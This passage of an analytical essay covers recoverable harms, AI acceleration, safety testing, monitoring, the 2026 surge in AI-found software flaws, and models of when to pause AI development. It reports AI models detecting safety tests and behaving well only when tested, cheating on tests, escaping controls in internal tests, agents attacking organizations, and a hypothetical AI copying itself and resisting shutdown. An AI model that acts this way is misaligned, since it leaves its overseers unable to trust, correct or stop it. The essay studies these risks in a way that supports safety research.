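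In 1946 physicists examined whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that physicists were right about the atmosphere and wrong about lithium-7, rather than the reverse. Two calculations are too few to show how often such experts make mistakes, but the lithium-7 error at Castle Bravo shows that outstanding scientists can overlook a reaction in a device they designed themselves.

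Humanity could survive the mistake because the bomb contained a limited amount of fuel. Nobody could have stopped the explosion once it began, but it could not keep growing. This limit did not protect the islanders who were exposed to the fallout.

### What makes a harm recoverable

These cases suggest that four things help people recover from an unforeseen harm: it stays limited in size or spread, it develops slowly, people can see it, and they can withdraw the technology that causes it.

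| | Limited? | Slow? | Visible? | Could people withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | No, worldwide | Yes, over decades | Only with instruments | Production, but not the gas already released |
| Castle Bravo | Yes, by the bomb's fuel | No | Yes, at once | Not once it exploded, but they could redesign later bombs |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | No, it reached users everywhere | Partly | Yes, within days | Yes, in about a day |
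| An AI able to defeat its makers | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

People can recover without having all four. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, but there was time to find the problem and stop making them. Castle Bravo left no time, but its size was limited. A reader of *Irretrievability* gives a more general rule from control theory, that people lose control when a system goes off course faster than they can correct it. A slow harm that nobody notices can therefore be as dangerous as a fast one.

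Seeing a harm also does little good unless it matters to someone who can stop it. Nielsen observes that markets have made aircraft very safe because crashes are obvious and expensive for airlines. Markets did much worse at preventing harm from asbestos and cigarettes, which take decades to cause disease, and from pollution, which mostly harms people other than the buyer. He expects many harms from superintelligence to be of these less visible kinds.

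Unlike chlorine or a bomb, the most dangerous kind of AI could deliberately remove all four protections. A capable AI with bad goals might copy itself to other computers, act before anyone could respond, conceal what it was doing and resist being shut down. Past recoveries are therefore weak evidence that people would recover from such a system. They are much better evidence about AI that gives bad medical advice or flatters its users, since those failures don't involve an AI resisting correction.

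The power to withdraw a system also needs protection from ordinary mistakes. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to protect its aging battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. As Yudkowsky recounts, they never regained contact, because the error had destroyed their only means of correcting it. An AI developer can reduce this danger by keeping a means of shutdown that does not depend on the model or its software, and by testing that shutdown on models still too weak to resist.

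## Whether danger grows gradually and the response keeps up

A means of shutdown is useful only if people learn in time that they need it. Supporters of iterative deployment expect that they will, because they think steady progress gives people warnings and time to act on them. For that to be true, capability has to grow without large jumps, danger has to appear in a mild form before it becomes catastrophic, and institutions have to respond quickly enough. Each claim needs its own evidence, since any one could be true while the others are false.

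### Jumps in older technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It compared each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, the expected value now would be 610. A new record of 800 is 190 units above that, so it has arrived 95 years early.

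Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. In some cases, the old trend was too unclear to be sure that the new record had departed from it. Excluding those cases, 12 trends (32%) had a jump of at least a century. The largest jumps include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, about 2,000 years early in message speed, and nuclear weapons, about 7,000 years early in energy per kilogram of explosive.

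These figures overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and supposes that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the 50.

The answer also depends on what people measure and which curve they fit to it. Nuclear weapons made no clear progress in energy per dollar, but their jump in energy per kilogram let a single aircraft destroy a city. On two measures of size, the Royal Navy's largest ships made 17 jumps of more than ten years' progress against a steady or exponential trend, but none against a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

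Two of the trends concerned AI. Chess programs showed no jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when a famous neural network won the 2012 competition. But ten years of AI progress is an enormous amount. The study would not have counted a jump of one year, which could still leave a regulator with rules written for much weaker systems.

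### Signs that AI is speeding up

Nobody has shown that AI made a jump of this kind in 2025 or 2026. The evidence suggests faster growth instead, partly because AI systems now help build their successors.

A benchmark called PostTrainBench tests part of that work. An AI system receives an openly available model and has to improve its performance. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, scores rose as follows:

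| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 41.8% |
| Locus, a research system using Opus 5 | August 2026 | 44.7% |

The best score by a model without such a system rose by about 2.2 points a month until March and about 3.7 points a month afterwards. This is consistent with acceleration, but three scores on one benchmark are too few to establish it. Locus scored more than ten points higher than Opus 5 alone, without any change to the underlying model. Testing a model once, before its release, therefore cannot show how capable it will become when other people build tools around it.

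The strongest statements come from inside the companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned about the pace, as Amodei has. He thinks AI is changing so fast that people find it increasingly hard to understand and control. He expects that AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves without human help, and that companies will choose to slow down for safety.

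By early November, Anthropic had added a warning to the filing for its planned share sale, saying it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). Companies have a legal incentive to tell investors about anything that might happen, so the warning is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. Two days later, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that evaluators thought Anthropic's pace had doubled.

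An OpenAI researcher who is very worried about AI still urges caution about this evidence. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026), the researcher writes that AI has made coding dramatically faster, but that research is still held back because people have to design experiments, interpret ambiguous results, decide what to scale up and when, and wait for large experiments to finish. The researcher sees no clear trend yet in how much AI helps with any of these. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from coding alone, though the researcher also considers even faster progress over the next few years a real possibility.

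### Why smooth progress can be too fast

Progress can be continuous and still leave people too little time to respond. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, distinguishes the speed of AI progress (how quickly AI becomes more capable) from its continuity (how well people can predict the next step from the previous ones).

Suppose a dangerous ability first causes minor harm at one level and could cause a catastrophe at eight times that level, which is three doublings away. If each doubling takes 12 months, people have 36 months after the first warning. If each takes 4 months, they have 12. If each advance speeds up the next, so that the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3, they have 21 months, although anyone who watched only the first doubling would have expected 36. The ability grows without a sudden jump in all three cases, but a law that takes two years to write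 and enforce would arrive in time only in the first.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would reply that the speed of adoption is what matters. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

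This argument is strong for offices and hospitals but much weaker for criminals, who do not need to rearrange a factory or satisfy a regulator. On August 31, 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) recounts that the agents started with an empty workspace and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The campaign reached 395 organizations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries.

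Forecasts are the best test of whether capability grows without jumps. Before each new model is tested, forecasters could write down how well they expect it to do on a fixed set of dangerous tasks, and evaluators could then count how often models did far better than forecast. To measure how much AI speeds up research, developers could have researchers complete similar projects with and without it every few months and publish the time saved. Both measurements would need to include models that companies use only internally, since those are the ones speeding up the research.

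### Models that recognize tests

Some dangers of AI appeared in a mild form first. Models cheated on programming tests for years before hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Researchers had since seen early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested.

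In September 2026, OpenAI published further examples of AI models misbehaving during testing. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports the company's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Misbehavior during testing is a warning that a company can act on, but there may be fewer such warnings from future models.

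The main reason is test awareness, a model's detection that someone is testing it. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, and a model that does so may give the answer its testers want instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) adds that unrealistic data or inconsistent replies from the tools in a test can reveal the test to the model.

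Tests can understate how often an AI model misbehaves if the model can detect them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 90% of tests, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.1% of them, a tenth of the true rate.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure usually support the claim that a model fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If the model recognized 90% of those tests, only 1,000 are evidence of its ordinary behavior, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognized 99.9%, only ten tests remain, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes that the tests the model didn't recognize were as tempting as the rest, but they may have been the least tempting.

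Testers could correct for a model recognizing their tests if they knew how often it happened. The easiest way to estimate this is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but the count can miss tests that the model recognizes without mentioning. It can also mislead when used to compare two models, because one may write less.

Test awareness may also make a model look less safe. In the cybersecurity exercises of 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organizations partly because they believed everything was simulated. They might have held back if they had thought the targets were real. A model that treats tests as games may behave worse in a test than elsewhere, and it is dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for a test.

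### The argument that tests are losing their meaning

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years and on AI for more than fifteen, argues that the problem will get much worse. Like MIRI, the researcher expects disaster if a model with goals that nobody intended becomes able to overpower humanity.

The author cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that training already produces such goals. Even someone who knew every mistake OpenAI had made would not have predicted that agents would sacrifice themselves for the group. Rewards during training had produced a tendency that they did not require.

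The author expects that researchers will soon be unable to test models for such goals. Researchers now use "honeypots", situations that seem to give a model a chance to misbehave unobserved, but a sufficiently capable model will recognize the trap and behave well. It will have read the safety rules and the code it runs in, and will be able to predict what it can get away with. The author also expects alignment scores to rise like those on every other benchmark, and models to argue persuasively that people should trust them with power. The author thinks AI may already have reached the highest level of capability at which reassuring evidence can be trusted, and concludes that pacing alone will not limit the long-term risk enough.

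This is a good argument against relying on good behavior in honeypots as evidence of safety, but misbehavior in a test is still evidence of a problem. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and the agents' instructions gave them plenty of reason to know it was one.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) instead blames that summer's incidents on faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. The OpenAI researcher agrees that basic measures could have stopped the attacks, but says they would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. Both are right. Better barriers would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents' behavior is still evidence about what training produces.

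### Watching real use and looking inside

One reply to the argument is to rely less on tests and more on monitoring. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI now monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehavior. When a model is doing real work, there is no test for it to recognize. Monitoring also covers situations that no tester thought of.

A model may still behave well because it expects someone to be watching. Monitoring also finds a problem only after the model has acted, so it suits dangers whose first instance is small. It works only where companies switch it on. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written papers with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies had in many cases not deployed safeguards internally. That leaves a gap where safeguards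 matter most, because companies use their most capable models internally first.

The UK's AI Security Institute has separately warned policymakers that monitoring is improving too slowly compared with the models themselves.

Researchers could also look at a model's internal activity instead of its answers. If they can find the pattern of activity that occurs when a model recognizes a test, they can suppress that pattern and repeat the test. If the model then behaves worse, it probably behaved well the first time because it recognized the test. This method would not depend on the model mentioning that it had noticed the test.

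But researchers have to find the right pattern, and suppressing it may change other things about the model. If the model's behavior stays the same, they cannot easily tell whether it is safe or whether they suppressed only part of what it knew. It is worth testing the method on a model deliberately trained to hide a bad habit, though a planted habit may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

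Developers could measure how well tests reveal danger by comparing test results with ordinary use. When OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, one kind of misbehavior was about 20 times as common in use as the company's simulation had predicted. If developers published this ratio for every model, and it grew from one generation to the next, that would support the OpenAI researcher. Developers could also plant faults in some models and record how many outside investigators find without being told which models are faulty. Neither measurement can establish what a model would do with enough power to defeat its makers, because nobody can safely give a model that much power to find out.

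### The flood of software flaws

Software security gives the best recent evidence on whether institutions act in time. Since Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI systems have found software flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on November 13, more than double the total for 2025.

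The response was large. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws Mythos had found. But in a single week in November, outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration suggested that hurried repairs were breaking systems.

The hardest part is often deciding which reports of software flaws deserve attention. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program with billions of installations, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in early 2026 because so many reports were AI-generated nonsense. The quality of the reports later became good, but they kept coming. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says they are easy to generate and rarely include a fix, while each takes hours or days to assess. Repairing a confirmed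 flaw is usually quick.

Suppose a team can assess four reports a day and receives three, so it keeps up. If the number of reports doubles to six, the backlog grows by two a day and reaches 730 after a year. Gradual growth in the number of flaws can therefore cause a sudden failure in the response, once reports arrive faster than people can assess them.

Attackers have become faster too. Programmers who find a serious flaw usually keep it secret until a fix is ready. In October 2026, several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Hackening* that the secret came out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who decided to release fixed versions early, said his team had heard only that something was coming in PHP, and had found the same flaw independently that night. According to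 Ezra and Zhang, attackers were trying to exploit the flaw on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix appeared.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who had a similar experience with another flaw, and concludes that an AI agent can now find a flaw from just a rumor. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, since an AI can work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

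There are reasons to expect defenders to catch up. Schneier predicts that the number of flaws found will rise as AI gets better at finding them, then fall as it runs out of flaws to find. But in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect defenders to take longer with cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems than with phones and web browsers, which companies can update easily. They think a few years of constant hacks may come first.

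Governments moved less smoothly than the software industry. The White House intervened in the release of Mythos without a law that gave it the authority or a threshold for when to act. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the attack on Hugging Face in July. In mid-November, Thallam was still proposing that Congress require companies to report such incidents.

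### Weaknesses in cryptography

The response to a potentially more serious discovery was calmer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, and they are keeping their methods secret.

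They said the public faced no immediate threat, largely because replacements already exist. The American standards body NIST has published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to it several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the NSA had called for a faster move.

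Cryptographers developed these standards because they feared quantum computers, but their work turned out to help with the danger from AI too, much as earlier research on supersonic aircraft helped scientists understand chlorofluorocarbons. This partly supports Wildavsky's view that general preparation is useful against surprises, although the standards also came from anticipation, since people foresaw that the old cryptography might fail.

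The companies also found the weaknesses before anyone is known to have used them, and had a strong interest in fixing them quickly. But the response has only begun. Two rich technology companies need months to replace their own cryptography, and many organizations will need longer. New standards can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and may be able to read later. According to the statement, American companies are not the only ones doing such research, so others may find the same weaknesses before the vulnerable cryptography is replaced.

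### Would the same response work elsewhere?

In software and cryptography, finding a danger is a large part of removing it, because programmers then know what to repair and can send the repair to millions of machines. But when a test shows that an AI model can help someone make a virus, doctors don't learn from it how to stop that virus. They also can't protect people overnight, because they have to make a vaccine, test it, distribute it and persuade people to take it.

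Like post-quantum cryptography, defenses against biological threats could be ready before anyone needs them. A vaccine against every kind of flu would be one such defense, and stockpiles of masks are a cruder one. Laboratories that make DNA to order can also check whether an order includes part of a dangerous pathogen. These measures take years to build, so work on them has to start well before the first attack.

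Loss of control to AI is an even harder case. If developers discover that their best model pursues the wrong goals, they can stop using it, but they have no tested alternative method for giving a model the right ones. They may also need AI to find the problem, repair it and check the repair, so the flaw could interfere with the repair in a way that a flaw in PHP does not. The OpenAI researcher fears that models may already be close to giving systematically biased advice about alignment.

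### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, defines an adaptation buffer as the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The gap exists because the first model with a given ability is very expensive, and it closes quickly because the cost of matching that model falls fast. Suppose the ability costs $100 million at first, and criminals can obtain it once it costs $10,000. If the cost falls to a tenth each year, the gap lasts four years. If it falls to a hundredth, the gap lasts two. Toner thinks that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

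For this reason she rejects attempts to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals forever. A government would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing power, and would end up watching everyone with a decent computer. Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* also observes. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them.

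Toner would lengthen the buffer by having companies keep new models private for a time, which delays its end, and by having researchers predict dangerous abilities before they arrive, so that preparation can start earlier. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, she thought the buffer for that ability had already begun.

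Events in 2026 suggest that the buffer for hacking is short. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and a cheap model that anyone could download carried out the print-software attack at the end of August. In early November, Mowshowitz reported that GLM 5.3, whose predecessor had been the best open model of the summer, had compromised the Firefox browser. These were different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the gap, but it looks closer to six months than to two years. Toner had also warned that a new technique could suddenly make existing models much more dangerous, and the gain Locus got from Opus 5 shows how that could happen.

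Secrecy can shorten the time available to respond to a danger. In Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Dave Kasten comments that Anthropic used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. The executive order he was discussing set a 30-day review period, so the government could lose as much time to a delay of that length as it gained from the review.

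Some people argue that defenders will always be ahead because they can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this advantage helps in some cases but should be only one part of the plan. A better model can find a flaw in a hospital's computer, but someone at the hospital still has to install the fix.

Toner does not apply the idea to loss of control. People have long experience adapting as dangerous tools spread to more people, but none with machines more capable than themselves. A model that escapes from its developer is at the frontier when it does so, so there may be no gap between when the ability first appears and when it first causes harm. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

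Governments could check whether institutions keep up by recording four dates for each dangerous ability: when a developer first saw it, when defenders learned of it, when a widely available model matched it, and when most of the people at risk had protection. Software companies could already supply much of this information. For biology, officials would have to rely partly on drills, such as timing how long a country takes to detect an unfamiliar infection and distribute masks. Developers could also run drills for loss of control, measuring how long they take to notice and stop a group of agents told to evade them.

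## What delay buys and what it costs

Slowing AI development would give institutions more time to prepare, but people would also face the dangers of existing systems for longer. Whether a delay makes people safer depends mainly on what researchers learn in the meantime.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk comes from staying in a dangerous situation, so it builds up with time. Step risk comes from each advance to something new, however long the advance takes. The risk that a model already in use turns against its developers is a state risk, because it could happen in any month. The chance that the next model is dangerous in a way nobody expected is a step risk.

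Suppose a developer's current model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month of use, and the move to its successor has a 10% chance of causing one. Three plans compare roughly as follows:

| Plan | State risk | Step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance after 6 months | 1.2% | 10% | 11.2% |
| Advance after 18 months, having learned nothing | 3.6% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Advance after 18 months, with research that halves the step risk | 3.6% | 5% | 8.6% |

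The extra year adds 2.4 percentage points of state risk, so it is worthwhile only if research removes more than 24% of the step risk. If the current model were five times as dangerous, the extra year would add 12 points, more than the whole step risk. Waiting could then help only if research also made the current model safer. Delay therefore adds the least risk while existing models are still fairly harmless.

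### A ceiling and a deadline

People who propose pacing often promise both that the risk will stay below some level and that the slowdown will end before a rival takes the lead. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a regulator can keep both promises.

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research produces stronger models, which speed up further research. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the risk from every later model. The monthly rate of catastrophe is

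(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*⁻ˢ

where *h* is the state risk of running the current model for a month, *k* is the step risk of one unit of progress, *v* is the progress made that month, and *s* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *s* halves the risk. If *s* stays at zero, a company that halves its speed takes twice as many months to cover the same ground. The step risk adds up to the same total as before, but the state risk doubles.

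A risk ceiling limits this monthly rate. The deadline limits how late the company may reach any level of capability, since a rival could overtake it at any point. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, about how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan's scenario starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months because progress is much faster by then.

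The ceiling is about 5% a month for three leading companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in all. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months is too short for the company to keep both promises under any policy.

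Gan finds a policy that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half. The rest continue to work on safety. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the assumed productivity.

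Customers get nothing for 30 months, but Gan estimates that they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The figure is that low only because better models and more computers make the later years worth far more than the early ones. Gan also assumes that the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months, which a company with no paying customers could hardly afford.

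A milder policy devotes 7.5 months to safety research and then gives customers 39% of the computing power. Customers lose only 4.1% of five-year value, but the policy works only if safety research is as productive as assumed, and it leaves an 8% risk.

The limit alone guarantees little safety. If the companies stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. Gan's policies make catastrophe much less likely because they stay well below the limit most of the time.

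### Where the numbers come from

These results follow from a set of assumptions, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the year for a rival to catch up are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group also judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce the 40%, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk.

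Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. Other forecasters think the danger is lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5–10%. A lower starting risk does not change the 57% and 69% thresholds if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion.

The results depend more on whether early safety knowledge still applies to stronger models. If half of it becomes useless, Gan's main policy works only if safety research is more productive than the scenario assumes. Irving's worry that today's models are poor evidence about later ones therefore applies to this policy too.

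Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples, a limit on capability research stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A pause could have this effect if alignment research stalls whenever capabilities research stops, as *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* suggests it might. But researchers in a pause today could still study existing models.

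Better evidence about research productivity would lower the cost of safety to customers. A regulator must impose the policy that costs customers 13% if research might be only 69% as productive as assumed, but can choose the policy that costs about a third as much if research is known to be at least as productive as assumed.

### The case for going faster

Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches the final level of capability. Over longer periods, state risk can be a reason to hurry. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that halting technological development is not safe if dangerous technology already exists.

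Suppose existing weapons have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization each year. If technology never improves, the chance of destruction over 1,000 years is 63%. If people take 100 years to develop a technology that removes the danger, the chance of destruction before then is about 10%, and if they take 50 years, it is about 5%. The steps along the way are equally risky at either speed, so going faster lowers the total risk.

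Growth can also help because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster development may raise the annual risk in the short run. But they expect good policy to make the risk rise and then fall as technology advances, so speeding up brings the safer period forward.

A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) describes an exception. If doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger per year, going faster raises step risk. The safest speed is then finite but still above zero.

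This is a strong argument against stopping technology forever, but a weak one against a short pause, since a two-year delay in the example adds only about 0.2 points of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider an acceleration of all technology, including the kinds that make people safer, but AI companies might speed up capabilities much more than safety.

The argument also depends on governments using wealth to improve safety. In a 2019 online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic objected that countries may build dangerous technology out of fear of their rivals, however rich they become, and that description fits the competition over AI well.

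Faster growth may not be worth much extra risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if extra consumption quickly loses its value as people get richer, they should accept very little risk of extinction, no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow. They should accept much more if it loses value slowly.

### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a different case for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics do.

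He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

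These limits show when a launch raises average life expectancy, but not what risk people should accept. Many would refuse a small chance of a very long life if the likely result was everyone's death. People also care about their children and the world continuing after them.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research cuts that risk by a fifth. If people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying each year, 2.5% of them die each year they wait. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 80% now and rises to about 83% after three years. After that it falls, because more people die waiting than the research saves. People should therefore launch after three years, even though the risk is still about 10%.

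Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

The assumption of a constant death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. The 170,000 deaths a day are about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, much less than the assumed 2.5%. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so relatively few of them would lose their chance at a longer life if launch were delayed by a few years. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the example is seven or eight years, and the risk at launch falls below 5%.

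Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and acknowledges that this leaves out other important considerations. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for their sake if it lowers the risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger risks, which is worrying if such people make the decision.

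Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that companies could stop training new models and still run the ones people already use. This kind of pause would delay new cures but keep existing services, so customers would lose much less than under Gan's main policy.

### Pausing early or late

For many cases, Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants something similar if a worldwide pause proves impossible. He thinks the most careful companies should wait until the last moment to use their lead over less careful rivals, because they could then do alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence.

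In the main scenario of Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company switches its research computers to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 17 of 18, because by then the current AI system is very dangerous to keep running and little further danger remains that new knowledge could prevent.

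A later pause works better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best pause then starts around month 9 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Late research is also more useful if the danger continues after capability reaches its final level.

The choice of when to pause therefore depends on how much more researchers can learn from very advanced models than from earlier ones, and on how safely a company can contain them during study. OpenAI's models broke out of their controls during internal tests in 2026, so a company that waits to pause until its models are very advanced should not assume that it can contain them.

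### Rivals

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to one that cares less about safety. In June 2026, Anthropic called for developers to prepare a way to slow or pause AI, but warned that a company or country slowing down alone could make everyone less safe (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). Amodei writes that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese models (quoted in Krym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

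Alexander uses "SURA" (Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness) to name the view that careful companies and countries must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that concerned employees should quit. He would prefer a worldwide pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows. He fears that stopping unconditionally would give up this fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a worldwide pause.

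Irving replies that Alexander is attacking a weak version of the idea. Irving's conditional pause ends if others do not follow, so the company would not permanently give up its place in the race. It could start with its own definition of the pause and tighten it later with other companies and governments. This is easier than getting rivals to agree on every detail before anyone stops.

Acting alone also has a legal advantage. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains that a company pausing on its own raises little concern under American antitrust law because it has made no agreement with its competitors. The joint pause that Alexander prefers could face more legal trouble, depending on how firmly the companies commit to it.

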